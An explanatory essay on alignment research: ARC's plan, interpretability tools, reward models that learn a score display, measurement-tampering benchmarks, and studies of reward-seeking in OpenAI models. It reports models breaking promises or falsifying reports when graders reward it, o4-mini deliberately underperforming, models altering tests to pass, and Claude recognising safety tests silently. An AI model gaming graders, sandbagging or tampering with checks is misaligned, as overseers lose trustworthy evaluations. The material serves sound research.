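Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. The plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026) depends on two bets: that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Christiano thinks the first is very likely true, gives the second less than even odds, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In 2021, Christiano gave a 50% chance that the reporter problem could be solved in the worst case.

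An explanation of why a model's answers are accurate in training could help predict when they will stop being accurate. For example, it could show that the model answers truthfully only when it classifies its situation as training. Christiano also thinks that explanations could let developers define a training goal by the causes of what people observe, although ARC has not worked on this much recently. In the vault, the diamond usually causes its own image on camera. If a photograph produced the same image instead, the usual explanation would no longer account for the prediction. People could treat that as a warning even if they couldn't translate any of the predictor's nodes.

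An outside critique, *ARC's research agenda* (2026), points out that the programme also needs a mathematically precise function that scores outputs as good or bad. For the SmartVault, this function would have to score a plan by what happens to the diamond. If its designers could define the function only by what people would conclude from the video, the plan would inherit the simulator's mistakes.

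AI companies have made more progress with tools that give useful readings without a full explanation. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads concepts from a language model's middle layers by calculating how small changes there affect later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards groups of activity that give poor readings. This version more reliably found the intermediate facts a model uses in its reasoning but doesn't state.

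Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further and trained a system to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary English. One copy of the model turns activations into text, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. Unlike ARC's reporter, the system is not trained on people's answers to questions, so training does not directly reward it for imitating their beliefs.

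Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the system to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail the engineer and gave an ethical reason. It didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but the text descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario and a safety evaluation. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026), the descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them it almost never said so.

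Nobody knows for certain what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. They also ran a test with a known answer, in which AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given the text descriptions did better than agents without them.

The design closely resembles the prize proposal to reward a reporter for helping another AI reconstruct the predictor's state, so the same objection applies. The two copies could develop a code whose wording carries information that a human reader would miss or misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. They found that the descriptions still became more informative during training. This is encouraging, but a generally informative description can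 still be wrong about the fact that matters.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made such tools a priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One reason for Anthropic's change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less from what it writes. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

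## The score bar: a reward model that learned the display

The human simulator in the vault is hypothetical, but in 2026 a small network trained to recognise rescues in a video game learned to read a display instead. Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals, built the game to test whether an agent could notice and correct such a mistake by itself.

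In the game, called Humans, people fleeing danger enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them off the right. Blocks stand in their way, and anyone who takes too long dies. The player has two commands. "Drill" makes the rightmost person cut through the block in front of them. "Explode" blows that person up, which clears the blocks on either side but also kills anyone nearby. A large yellow frowning face appears after an explosion to remind human players that it was a bad move. The true score is the number of people saved, and each rescue lengthens a yellow bar at the top of the screen. The best strategy is to drill whenever someone reaches a block, but pressing "drill" constantly works almost as well.

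A person played several games efficiently, and every rescue was marked in the recordings. Armstrong used these recordings to train a reward model, a network that estimates how much reward a situation deserves. It received the ten frames before each rescue and the ten after, and learned to recognise these moments almost perfectly, even in recordings held back from training.

Edited frames showed that the model had learned to respond mainly to the bar. It rarely gave a reward when a person walked off the screen but the bar did not grow, and it gave one much more often when the bar grew but nobody left.

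This made no difference until a second program learned to play for the model's rewards. Whenever this program blew somebody up, the frowning face covered the score bar in yellow, and the reward model gave a larger reward than it did for a rescue. Armstrong trained the model several times, and the face earned a reward in every run, while the explosion itself earned one only in some. The program therefore learned to blow people up one after another to bring up the face, which was meant as a warning against explosions.

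### A reward that penalises the trick

To detect the problem, the agent compared the high-reward moments in the human recordings with those in its own play. A classifier could tell the two sets apart after one pass through the data, but took longer to tell early levels from later ones. So the agent's successes differed from the person's more than early levels differed from later ones. The agent might have found a new way to save people, without anything being wrong. It could then have asked a person, but Armstrong wanted to see how far it could get without help.

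The agent trained a second reward model on the same recordings, with its own high-reward moments added as examples that deserve no reward. A program that played for this corrected reward pressed "drill" all the time, which is close to the best strategy. The program's high-reward moments were also hard to distinguish from those in the recordings.

Armstrong then tried combining the two models, since the agent could not be sure which was right. When the agent played to maximize whichever reward was lower, it saved nearly everyone, whether it compared the two at each moment or over a whole game. Averaging the rewards was riskier. The agent did almost as well when the corrected reward had twice the weight of the original, but equal weights gave unstable results, and giving the original twice the weight was disastrous.

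### What the corrected model still rewards

A forum commenter called swaraag repeated the experiment, ran further tests and published the code. Swaraag measured how strongly each reward model responded to two kinds of edited frame. When the bar grew without a rescue, the response was 0.578 in the original model and 0.597 in the corrected one. When a rescue happened but the bar was frozen, the response was close to zero in both. Varying the number of added negative examples from none to Armstrong's 720 made little difference.

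The correction had stopped the explosions, but the reward still depended on the bar. Swaraag thought the bar's growth was probably necessary and sufficient for reward in both models. "Sufficient" may be too strong, since a response of about 0.6 is well short of full reward.

The corrected agent still played well because neither of its two commands can lengthen the bar without saving someone. Once the yellow face no longer earns reward, the agent can earn reward only by rescuing people. An agent that could draw on the screen could also earn it by drawing a longer bar.

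Swaraag then added frames in which a person escapes but the bar stays frozen, and labelled them as deserving reward. As few as 40 of these frames changed the model. On levels it had not seen in training, its response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191, and its response to a rescue with the bar frozen rose above zero. The comment doesn't include the size of that rise or the variation between training runs, so this is promising evidence from a single informal test.

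No amount of ordinary play can produce these frames, because the game lengthens the bar at every rescue, so Swaraag had to redraw the pictures. The negative examples came from the agent's own play, so none of them showed the bar growing without a rescue either. They trained the model to give no reward for the yellow face, which it could learn without changing how it scored the bar.

If we consider only whether a person is saved and whether the bar grows, four simple rules fit everything in ordinary play:

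| What earns reward | Rescue with the bar frozen | Bar grows without a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| A rescue | Reward | No reward |
| The bar growing | No reward | Reward |
| Both together | No reward | No reward |
| Either one | Reward | Reward |

Swaraag's frames exclude the second and third rules but not the fourth. A model that followed the fourth rule and rewarded either event would fit all the new labels and still respond fully to the bar alone. The reward model's response to the bar alone fell anyway, so something in the way the network learns must have favoured the first rule over the fourth. We would also need frames in which the bar grows without a rescue, labelled as deserving no reward, to exclude the fourth rule by data alone.

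Counterfactual data can therefore separate things that more ordinary data cannot, but only those that somebody thought to separate. Even with both kinds of edited frame, the model would still score rescues from pictures of people walking off the screen, so a convincing animation of an escape would earn the same reward as a real one. Someone also has to know the right label, which is easy in a game with known rules but hard in the vault, where the most important cases are the ones people cannot understand.

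The quantity of such data matters too. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs of land birds and water birds, most of them in front of a matching background. Although the training photographs include some exceptions, an ordinary classifier identified about 85% of the birds correctly overall but only 51% in the combination of bird and background it found hardest. A model may still rely heavily on a shortcut when only a few of its training examples contradict it.

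### Several measurements that can disagree

The game has one display, which is never wrong. Real outcomes often leave several traces, and someone who fakes one may fail to fake the rest. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these failures could help a model recognise successful deception.

They built four sets of texts, each paired with several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. In a trusted set, the measurements are always right. In a larger untrusted set, some cases are *fake positives*, in which every measurement indicates success although the outcome did not occur. The model must distinguish these from real successes without seeing the true answers for the untrusted set.

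| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | An example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object stays in a Python list | The list's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed contents | The code removes the diamond, leaves a rock of the same hardness and rewrites the other two checks |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI forges the evidence |
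| Text properties | A text meets a given condition | Three changes that a rewriting program makes if the condition holds | Other conditions lead to similar changes |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Test cases | A program that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

The diamond programs follow the SmartVault closely. In each one, a protector takes one to four actions and a robber three to five, drawn from 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones. Trusted programs use only the easy templates, which never lead to tampering. The training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and a tenth of the untrusted programs are fake positives.

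Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for a way to extract the true outcome from the models' internal activity. Training a classifier on trusted cases isn't enough, because "the outcome occurred" and "all the measurements are positive" fit those cases equally well.

The most successful method looks for evidence of tampering. When the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one. The method trains a probe to separate untrusted cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases. The hope is that the probe will also recognise tampering that falsified every measurement, though its training data contains no labelled examples of this.

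A second method, dirtiness probing, trains a probe to separate trusted successes from apparent successes in the untrusted set. It relies on fake positives looking stranger than real ones. A third removes the direction in the model's activity that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on what remains. A fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model without training it to predict "all positive" on untrusted cases that look successful. This could weaken the link between signs of tampering and that prediction.

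Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues report 0.93 for the probe for evidence of tampering, 0.91 for dirtiness probing and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. They give conflicting accounts of how close these scores come to those of a probe trained on the true answers.

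The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the probe for tampering was again the best method, but it was far from perfect. On text properties, it clearly beat the simple methods but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no method did significantly better than the simple ones. The methods may have done poorly on these last two datasets because failed tampering does not leave strong evidence in them. The models also had difficulty predicting the measurements.

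Daniels and colleagues later repeated the tampering probe on two of the datasets. It scored 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. They give the earlier scores as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect small differences in how they trained the underlying models explain the improvement, and warn against comparing the figures directly.

They also tested their own method, ACE, which does not use the measurements of untrusted cases. It trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted cases, finds the untrusted cases where they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently there. One classifier may then learn to represent the outcome and the other the measurements. ACE came within one percentage point of the tampering probe on the diamond programs and did much better than the simple methods on the stories.

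Something still has to determine which of ACE's two classifiers represents the outcome. Daniels and colleagues assume that the AI never tampers when the outcome has really occurred, so when the classifiers disagree, they trust the one that indicates failure. This rule could fail on stories in which someone else tampers with the measurements to make it look as if the AI missed its target. For other tasks, a few labelled examples from new situations could settle the choice. The method also assumes that the untrusted data contains cases where the outcome or its usual sign occurs without the other. Unedited recordings of Humans would not help, because every rescue in them lengthens the bar. Even with suitable data, the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

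All these scores come from fixed sets of texts, in which nothing was trying to evade the detector. Roger and colleagues note that an agent trained to avoid leaving evidence might produce many perfect deceptions and few failed ones. The tampering probe would then have little to learn from. People could add counterfactual data by faking one or two measurements themselves, which may be possible even when faking all of them is too hard.

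### Salience, ease of learning and length

Armstrong says the reward model made this mistake because a growing yellow bar is a much simpler concept than a person walking off the screen. "Simpler" could mean that the bar is more noticeable in the picture, that a network learns it from fewer examples, or that it has a shorter description.

These can differ. Suppose a reward model multiplies the signal from a rescue by a weight a, multiplies the signal from the bar by a weight b, and adds the results. Both signals are equally easy to describe, but the bar changes more of the picture, so a rescue gives the first signal a value of 1 and the second a value of 3. (The figures are invented.) Both weights start at zero, and ordinary training changes each in proportion to the size of its signal, so b is always three times a. An ordinary rescue should earn a reward of 1, so a + 3b = 1, which gives a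 = 0.1 and b = 0.3.

A rescue with the bar frozen then earns 0.1, and the bar alone earns 0.9. The bar dominates even though its description is no shorter. If the two signals were equally strong, each would earn 0.5, and the model would reward a mixture of the two. Daniels and colleagues describe a similar effect in classifiers, in which ordinary training without a strong bias towards one concept tends to settle on a boundary between them.

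The same arithmetic may explain why Swaraag's frames worked. If a rescue with the bar frozen must also earn 1, then a must be 1, which leaves b at 0. The reward for the bar alone disappears even though no example penalised it. This model cannot represent the rule "reward either one", because an ordinary rescue would then earn 2. A neural network can represent that rule, which may partly explain why the measured response fell to 0.191 rather than to zero.

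Description length again depends on the language. For a network that receives only pixels, "more yellow in the top strip" is probably shorter than "a person left on the right, and did not die or explode". But the game's program presumably counts the people saved and uses the count to draw the bar. In the program's terms, the rescue is shorter to describe, because a description of the bar includes the rescue plus some drawing instructions.

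Armstrong's experiment does not separate the three meanings of "simplest". The bar is bright, stays in one place and changes in a single way, so it is probably simplest in all three senses. The strong response to the yellow face suggests that the amount of yellow matters, which would fit salience as the explanation, but "yellow at the top" is also a short description and probably an easy one to learn.

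Further experiments could separate them. Making the bar thin and grey would reduce its salience but hardly change its description. To measure ease of learning, researchers could train one network with the bar hidden and another with the people hidden, then compare how many examples each needs.

An older experiment is weak evidence against salience as a general explanation. In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. As OpenAI describes it, the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. The coin is a visible object, while running right requires very little attention to the picture, so the agent did not just pick the most noticeable thing. Running right is probably both easier to learn and shorter to describe, so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered. Running right is also a goal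 about position in the level, not about a display, so a preference for easy rules does not always lead to a goal about a sensor.

The tampering benchmark provides some evidence about computation. To predict what the checks on the vault will report, a model plausibly has to work out whether the diamond is there and then what the tampering does, so predicting the true outcome would take less computation than predicting the measurements. Roger and colleagues expected training on trusted cases alone to work here if the untrusted cases were not too different. On the diamond programs, however, four other methods did better. On the stories, some probes trained on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fake successes above real ones. This may be because the untrusted stories deliberately include real profits made by hacking or forgery, which sound like tampering.

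These preferences don't matter if the training data already separates the two concepts. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that when the data never separates them, some classifiers make no mistakes in training and still rely on the wrong feature.

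## Language models that aim at the grader

Armstrong's reward model learned to track a score bar because the bar grew at every rescue. Language models are trained on a similar signal of success. Developers first train them on text and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and an automated *grader* scores each attempt, for instance by running tests on the model's code. The score is evidence of whether the model did the task, as a camera reading is evidence of what is in a room. A model that tries to do the task and one that tries to get a high score behave alike as long as the grader gives high scores only to attempts that do the task.

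These models learn about users, developers and tests from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they undergo no explicit change of ontology and have no old goal to restate in new terms. But training still affects which of these things a model's behaviour tracks, so it may track a proxy instead of the intended goal.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports research from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. A model that scores well without representing any of these is not reward-seeking. The definition covers models that value approval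 for its own sake and models that want it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals.

In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and stray text after the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is hard to measure from a model's written reasoning, because the model can act on beliefs about the grader that it never writes down. Another method is to state the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise the test. One model sided with the user, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so.

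Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents:

1. The researchers describe a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops.
2. A language model turns this description into about 4,600 memos, articles and transcripts for each party. The documents describe only what each party prefers, since a model could simply imitate any AI that they showed obeying the grader.
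3. One copy of the model under study trains on these documents. A second copy trains on documents in which the two parties' preferences are swapped.
4. Both copies write code, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The *grader gap* is the rate of comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader wants them, minus the rate in the copy that believes the grader wants loops. It is 100 points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the leadership, and 0 for one that the documents don't affect.

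The method needs two parties in conflict because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In an early version, the documents described only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. A model that wants to please users might likewise infer what users want from what the grader prefers. This inference no longer works if the documents state that users want the opposite.

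The method also depends on a translation, because the model has to connect the word "grader" in the documents with whatever it represents as the source of its rewards. Højmark and colleagues expect this to work because users, developers and graders are so important to a model's situation that any capable model will represent them. For comparison, they included an invented EU law on coding style, which doesn't have that importance.

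They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training for this, and the original model already leaned that way. Still, this makes a single gap hard to interpret, and changes in the gap between versions of one model are better evidence.

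### How the gap grew

The main test used four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. They came from a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning aimed at improving its abilities, and had received no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and two directions. The styles were deliberately neutral, such as single or double quotation marks. All the copies then wrote code in 14 sets of tasks.

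Averaged over these tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was the user, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later checkpoint wasn't just better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but smaller or uncertain on some others, including a set of ordinary programming exercises.

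The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. To finish a task, the model needed a tool it could get only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
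|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it was trained on any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already acted as if it did. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

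All of these results come from one training run, and most come from short tasks. Each reported rate also comes from a single round of training on the documents. When the researchers repeated one round five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions ranged only from 82% to 86%, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

### Reasoning about the score

The model's written reasoning changed in a similar direction during the same training run. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. They report that the share of alignment-test samples in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment tests. Metagaming in general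 also became more common in tests of difficult engineering.

Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, since metagaming increased steadily in one test while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also increasingly used words such as "scoreboard" and "watchers" to refer to oversight outside the task. A researcher who searched only for "grader" would have missed those passages, which is a small example of how matching ontologies can go wrong.

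Apollo had noticed something similar in another OpenAI model, o4-mini. Højmark described the finding in a reply to a reader and said the team had left it out of an earlier paper because they didn't have time to validate it properly. The researchers tested the model in a setting where a high score would have unwelcome consequences for it. After they trained it not to take covert actions, it deliberately underperformed in 0 of 600 samples. After further training on capabilities, it did so in 14 of 600.

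In many of those 14 samples, the model tried to work out how the test was scored, wrongly concluded that its developers wanted a low score, and answered so as to get one. Apollo called this "reward process sycophancy". The share of samples with such reasoning rose by about 12 percentage points in that test and by less on average across the others. A model that just tried to answer the questions would not have made this mistake. Aiming at the grader can therefore go wrong even when the grader is sound, because the model may misjudge what the grader rewards.

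Later training can make models write less about scoring, but it may be unclear how their underlying reasoning has changed. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of o3's capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model was behaving well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

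### What models learn from cheating

A grader can also reward the wrong thing, such as a program that passes its tests without doing what the user asked. Researchers call this reward hacking. It differs from reward-seeking because a model might learn one trick and repeat it without representing the grader.

To find out whether the two go together, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by altering the tests. The documents mentioned none of these tricks, so a model that had learned only a trick should not have changed its coding style. But in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points before Redwood's training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression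 that the training had a deeper effect on the OpenAI model.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. They found that learning to cheat in these environments can lead to severe misalignment that extends far beyond the model's attitude to graders.

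One possible remedy is telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that its instructions no longer conflict with what earns reward. Højmark and colleagues report that earlier studies found this partly effective. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same effect from documents. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating earned reward. For comparison, they trained other models in a version with the loopholes closed. The documents did not protect the model against broader misalignment.

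This result matters for the contrastive method, which also uses documents to change beliefs. The documents evidently changed o3's beliefs enough to affect how it wrote code and whether it kept a promise. But if a model showed no gap, that might be because the documents had not affected it deeply enough.

Models that show an interest in graders are not always broadly misaligned. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on the o3 run and found no misaligned answers. They also saw very little successful reward hacking during that part of training.

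### One short goal or many

Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because tracking the grader is one strategy that scores well in many environments. This suggests that simplicity may favor reward-seeking. A model may train on thousands of tasks with different goals, such as sorting a list or proving a theorem, and "do what the grader rewards" is a single short goal that covers them all.

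As an invented example, suppose 1,000 tasks each have a goal that takes 40 bits to describe. Listing all the goals takes 40,000 bits. If the model already has about a million concepts, including one for the grader, picking out that concept takes only about 20 bits.

But a model trained on human writing also has a concept of what a user intends. The single goal "do what the user intends" covers every task too, so the model doesn't have to store each intended goal separately. Picking out that concept takes about 20 bits as well.

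The two short goals differ in length once the grader makes mistakes. Suppose it rewards something the user would not want in 50 of the 1,000 tasks. A model that follows the user's intentions can match the rewards only if it also stores those exceptions. Identifying each one takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 500 bits, plus another 20 to refer to the grader. If all 50 tasks share some feature, such as tests that the model can alter, the model could replace the list with a single bad habit that takes perhaps 100 bits to store.

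| What the model's behaviour tracks | Grader always right | Grader wrong in 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate goal for each task | 40,000 bits | 40,000 bits |
| What the user intends, plus a list of exceptions | 20 bits | 540 bits |
| What the user intends, plus one bad habit | 20 bits | 120 bits |
| What the grader rewards | 20 bits | 20 bits |

On these figures, aiming at the grader has no advantage in description length until the grader makes mistakes. People's mistakes in the SmartVault favoured the human simulator for the same reason.

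Aiming at the grader usually takes more computation than just doing the task, because the model has to work out the right answer and then how the grader will check it. It takes less if the model can see the tests and passing them is easier than understanding the request. The smallest-change criterion doesn't apply, because no new model of the world replaces an old one.

A goal can also have an advantage because training reinforces it more often. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a forum post about simple models of reinforcement learning, explains why varied training may favour general patterns such as reward-seeking, provided that what a model learns in one environment carries over to others. In an invented example with 1,000 tasks, training would reinforce a task-specific habit in one task and reward-seeking in all of them. But it would also reinforce following the user's intentions in at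 least 950. Generality explains why a model might learn something broader than a list of habits, but is a much weaker explanation of why it would follow the grader instead of the user.

More training data may not remove the proxy. In Armstrong's game, a few edited frames with the right labels weakened the link between reward and the score bar, but here the labels come from the grader. If developers correct the grader's 50 mistakes, a model that tracks the grader will change its behaviour to match and still get full marks, much as the reward of the agent with the magic box always followed the camera. The corrections do remove the proxy's advantage of having a shorter description, which could matter for a model whose goal is not yet fixed.

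### Habits without a concept of reward

The argument from simplicity assumes that training searches for a goal that accounts for the rewards. In 2022, Alex Turner doubted that trained agents want reward, because he argued that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. Suppose a robot receives a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. If it was tracking the rubbish when it acted, training strengthens that tracking. Training strengthens a thought about reward only if the robot already had that thought and it contributed to the action.

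Turner also denied that selecting systems for high reward must produce systems that want reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, the same training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people want many other things. On this view, a short description of a goal has no effect on training unless something in the system already computes it.

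Paul Christiano replied that a system that understands the world well will tend to do better in training by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training will favour the first approach over time. This requires that the actions that earn the most reward sometimes differ from those that complete the task, as they do in the right-hand column of the table. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the dispute, names the writer Gwern as another critic, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning methods.

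Turner has since conceded that pretraining changes part of the argument. A language model has already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be present early enough for training to strengthen them. The model's existing concepts also make the grader easy to point to, just as they do the user's intentions. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, for example by tampering with it. The contrastive method does not test this prediction, since a model can use the quotation marks it predicts a grader will prefer without pursuing the score itself.

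*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that several accounts of what drives an AI fit its behaviour in training equally well. They make different predictions about what happens when beliefs or circumstances change:

| What training produced | The model learns that the grader now rewards a different style | A cheat stops earning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of whatever the grader rewards | It changes its style | It drops the cheat |
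| Habits that reward strengthened | It keeps its old style | It goes on cheating |
| Pursuit of what the user intends | It changes only if it thinks the user agrees | It was not cheating in the first place |

The coding results fit the first row better than the other two. A fixed habit of using double quotation marks cannot explain why two copies of one model moved in opposite directions, each towards the style it associated with the grader. A wish to serve the user cannot explain it either, because in the documents the user preferred the opposite style to the grader.

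Ordinary use provides some support for the second row. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), a forum essay, distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. Its author thinks many common faults of coding assistants are reflexes, because they persist after a user has made clear that they are unwelcome. The author also accepts that models adapt to their beliefs about graders. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given range of situations, because one model may well act on reflex in some situations and pursue reward flexibly in others.

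Evidence from inside a model is also mixed. A reader's comment on the researchers' forum post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found internal representations of being graded, and suppressing them lowered the model's reward, so they affect its behaviour. But suppressing them mostly reduced habits of style and presentation, and no severe misbehaviour appeared. The representations were also less active when people used the model than in the training environments they came from.

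These measurements are much weaker evidence about simplicity. The late o3 checkpoint followed the grader far more than the early one, although both had presumably learned about graders from text, so having an easily learned concept of a grader is not enough by itself. Redwood's models followed the grader more after training that rewarded cheating, as expected from the argument about mistakes. But o3's grader gap grew during a period with very little observed cheating. Either varied training can produce reward-seeking without obvious mistakes by the grader, or o3's graders were rewarding subtler things that users did not want.

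An experiment could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on either 10 or 1,000 kinds of task, with graders that are either always right or wrong 5% of the time. If variety alone makes models more likely to aim at the grader, the gap should be larger with 1,000 kinds of task even when the graders make no mistakes. If the graders' mistakes are the cause, the gap should stay small unless the graders sometimes reward the wrong things.

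## Natural latents: when a translation is guaranteed

The rules examined so far choose the simplest of a set of candidate translations. One could instead define goals using only concepts that any accurate model of the same things must contain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains a given concept, even if the two models look nothing alike inside.

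Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models predict at least two *observables*, X₁ and X₂, which could be the readings of two instruments or the states of two places. Each model explains the observables with a *latent*, a hidden variable such as the bias of a coin. The agents give the same probability to every combination of observables, and each agent's latent accounts for everything the observables have in common. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Anyone who knew the value of his latent could then work out the value of hers.

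### The two conditions and the theorem

A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** someone who already knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each observable alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). We can leave out either observable and still recover Λ.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. You can estimate it very well from any one chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give you almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

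With more than two observables, redundancy can mean two things. Wentworth and Lorell require each observable to determine Λ by itself. An earlier version, in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, requires only that we can recover Λ when any single observable is missing. Its guarantee is also weaker, since Bob's latent then determines the probability of each value of Alice's latent but not the value itself.

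By the translation theorem, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. To see why naturalness is enough, suppose that Bob's latent left two values of Λ possible. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so there would be some chance that X₁ indicated one value of Λ and X₂ the other. But X₁ and X₂ always indicate the same value, because Λ is redundant, so Bob's latent must leave only one value possible.

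For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as a latent, since someone who knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition. No weaker condition would cover every latent Bob might choose, although a weaker one might be enough if Alice knew more about how Bob's model works. We have to assume from the start that Alice's latent satisfies mediation. Otherwise a constant would qualify, because it is a function of everything, as a reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out.

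This result applies to changes of ontology, such as the one in de Blanc's example of a temperature-keeping program. If temperature is natural over two parts of the region the program controls, then any new theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and explains what they have in common must contain something that determines the temperature.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the function that translates Bob's latent into Alice's, or that the function is short. A direct translator could exist for the diamond in the vault and still have a longer description than the human simulator.

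### Errors, and a coin

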